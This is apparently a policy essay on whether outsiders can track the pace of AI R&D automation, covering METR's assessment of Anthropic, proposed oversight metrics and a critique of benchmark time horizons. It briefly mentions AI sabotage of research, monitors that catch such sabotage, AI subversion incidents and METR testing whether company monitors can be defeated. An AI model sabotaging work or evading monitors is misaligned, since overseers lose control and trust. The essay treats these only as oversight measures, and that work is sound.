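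### A small team that kept up

METR's assessment of Anthropic is strong evidence that people can still track the pace of AI development. In eleven weeks, METR's small team detected that the pace had roughly doubled. This took about six person-months of work, a tiny amount compared with the research it covered.

The result still came late. The faster pace began around October 2025, but METR didn't start its work at the company until August 2026. Some delay was unavoidable, because detecting a change in pace takes months of data. But METR could have started earlier if it had already had access, so secrecy was a bigger obstacle to this kind of tracking than the speed of progress. The team also didn't check the individual results behind the pace it measured, because doing so would have taken far more people.

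### Measuring automation directly

Companies could publish much of the evidence that outsiders now have to ask for. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics of how far AI has taken over research and how this affects human oversight. It defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI R&D needs and how much it gets. A company with skilled reviewers can still have a gap if it chooses to skip reviews to save time.

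Six of the metrics are especially relevant to whether developers are keeping track:

| Metric | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time by activity | Whether staff spend the time AI saves on checking its work | Time spent checking doesn't show how well people check |
| Defects in AI-produced work, by level of review | Whether errors get past reviewers | Staff may review the riskiest work most closely |
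| Share of deliberate sabotage that monitors catch in tests | How well oversight works | The test doesn't show how often AI attempts sabotage unprompted |
| Division of compute between activities | Whether more of it goes to running AI researchers | Companies may classify the same work differently |
| Compute's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing staff | The share also rises when a company buys chips for a larger model |
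| Actions AI may take without approval | Where people have given up control | A permission may rarely matter in practice |

These metrics, unlike benchmarks, don't stop working when models become too capable. For example, a company can record how its researchers spend their time whether AI does 10% or 90% of the work.

Some metrics are most informative together. Suppose 2% of changes to a company's code have defects when people review them and 6% do when people don't. If the unreviewed share rises from 10% to 50%, the overall defect rate goes from 2.4% to 4%. If the number of changes also doubles, the number of faulty changes more than triples. The defect rate for reviewed code would still be 2%, so reporting only that rate would hide the increase. The comparison between reviewed and unreviewed code would be more reliable if the company chose at random which changes to review, at least among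 those where a mistake would do little harm.

Companies may reasonably want to keep some of these numbers secret. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry totals. With so few leading companies, totals offer limited protection. If only two companies report, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. The proposed count of AI subversion incidents covers attempts to subvert AI R&D, so it might leave out a breach of an outside system such as Medicare's.

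### What published data makes possible

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish data on how well AI performs in their own work, which outsiders can use to challenge the benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares models' time horizons on real internal tasks with the horizons implied by the same models' ECI scores on METR's scale. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

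The gap is real, but an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that no model could complete, such as those with wrong instructions. If 15% of real tasks are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve like METR's, raising the required success rate from 80% to 94% shortens the horizon by the same factor as raising it from 50% to 80%. If that factor is five, impossible tasks alone make the real-world horizon five times shorter. With 19% impossible tasks, it would be about 32 times shorter, and with more than 20%, no model could reach 80% at any task length.

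Naam considers the objection that some tasks may have been impossible. To settle this, companies would need to report why tasks failed as well as how many did. He could not make the same comparison for Anthropic because it has not released similarly detailed data, and he calls on the company to join a race to publish.

### Access for outside assessors

Even when companies publish figures, they choose what to count, so outside assessors matter. METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. People who read only the report therefore had a much weaker basis for trusting its conclusion than METR did.

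Assessors can also test whether a company's own tracking works. METR has tried to defeat the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal agents. This kind of test is similar to the sabotage metric in the table, and it measures how well the monitoring works, which a company has an incentive to overstate.

Access helps the public less if the assessor can't share what it learned. In the Anthropic assessment, METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what the company wanted to withhold. Publishing the evidence after a year would help competitors less, but by then the company would have replaced the models it described. A second assessor with the same access could report much sooner whether it interpreted the evidence the same way, without the company having to publish more of it.
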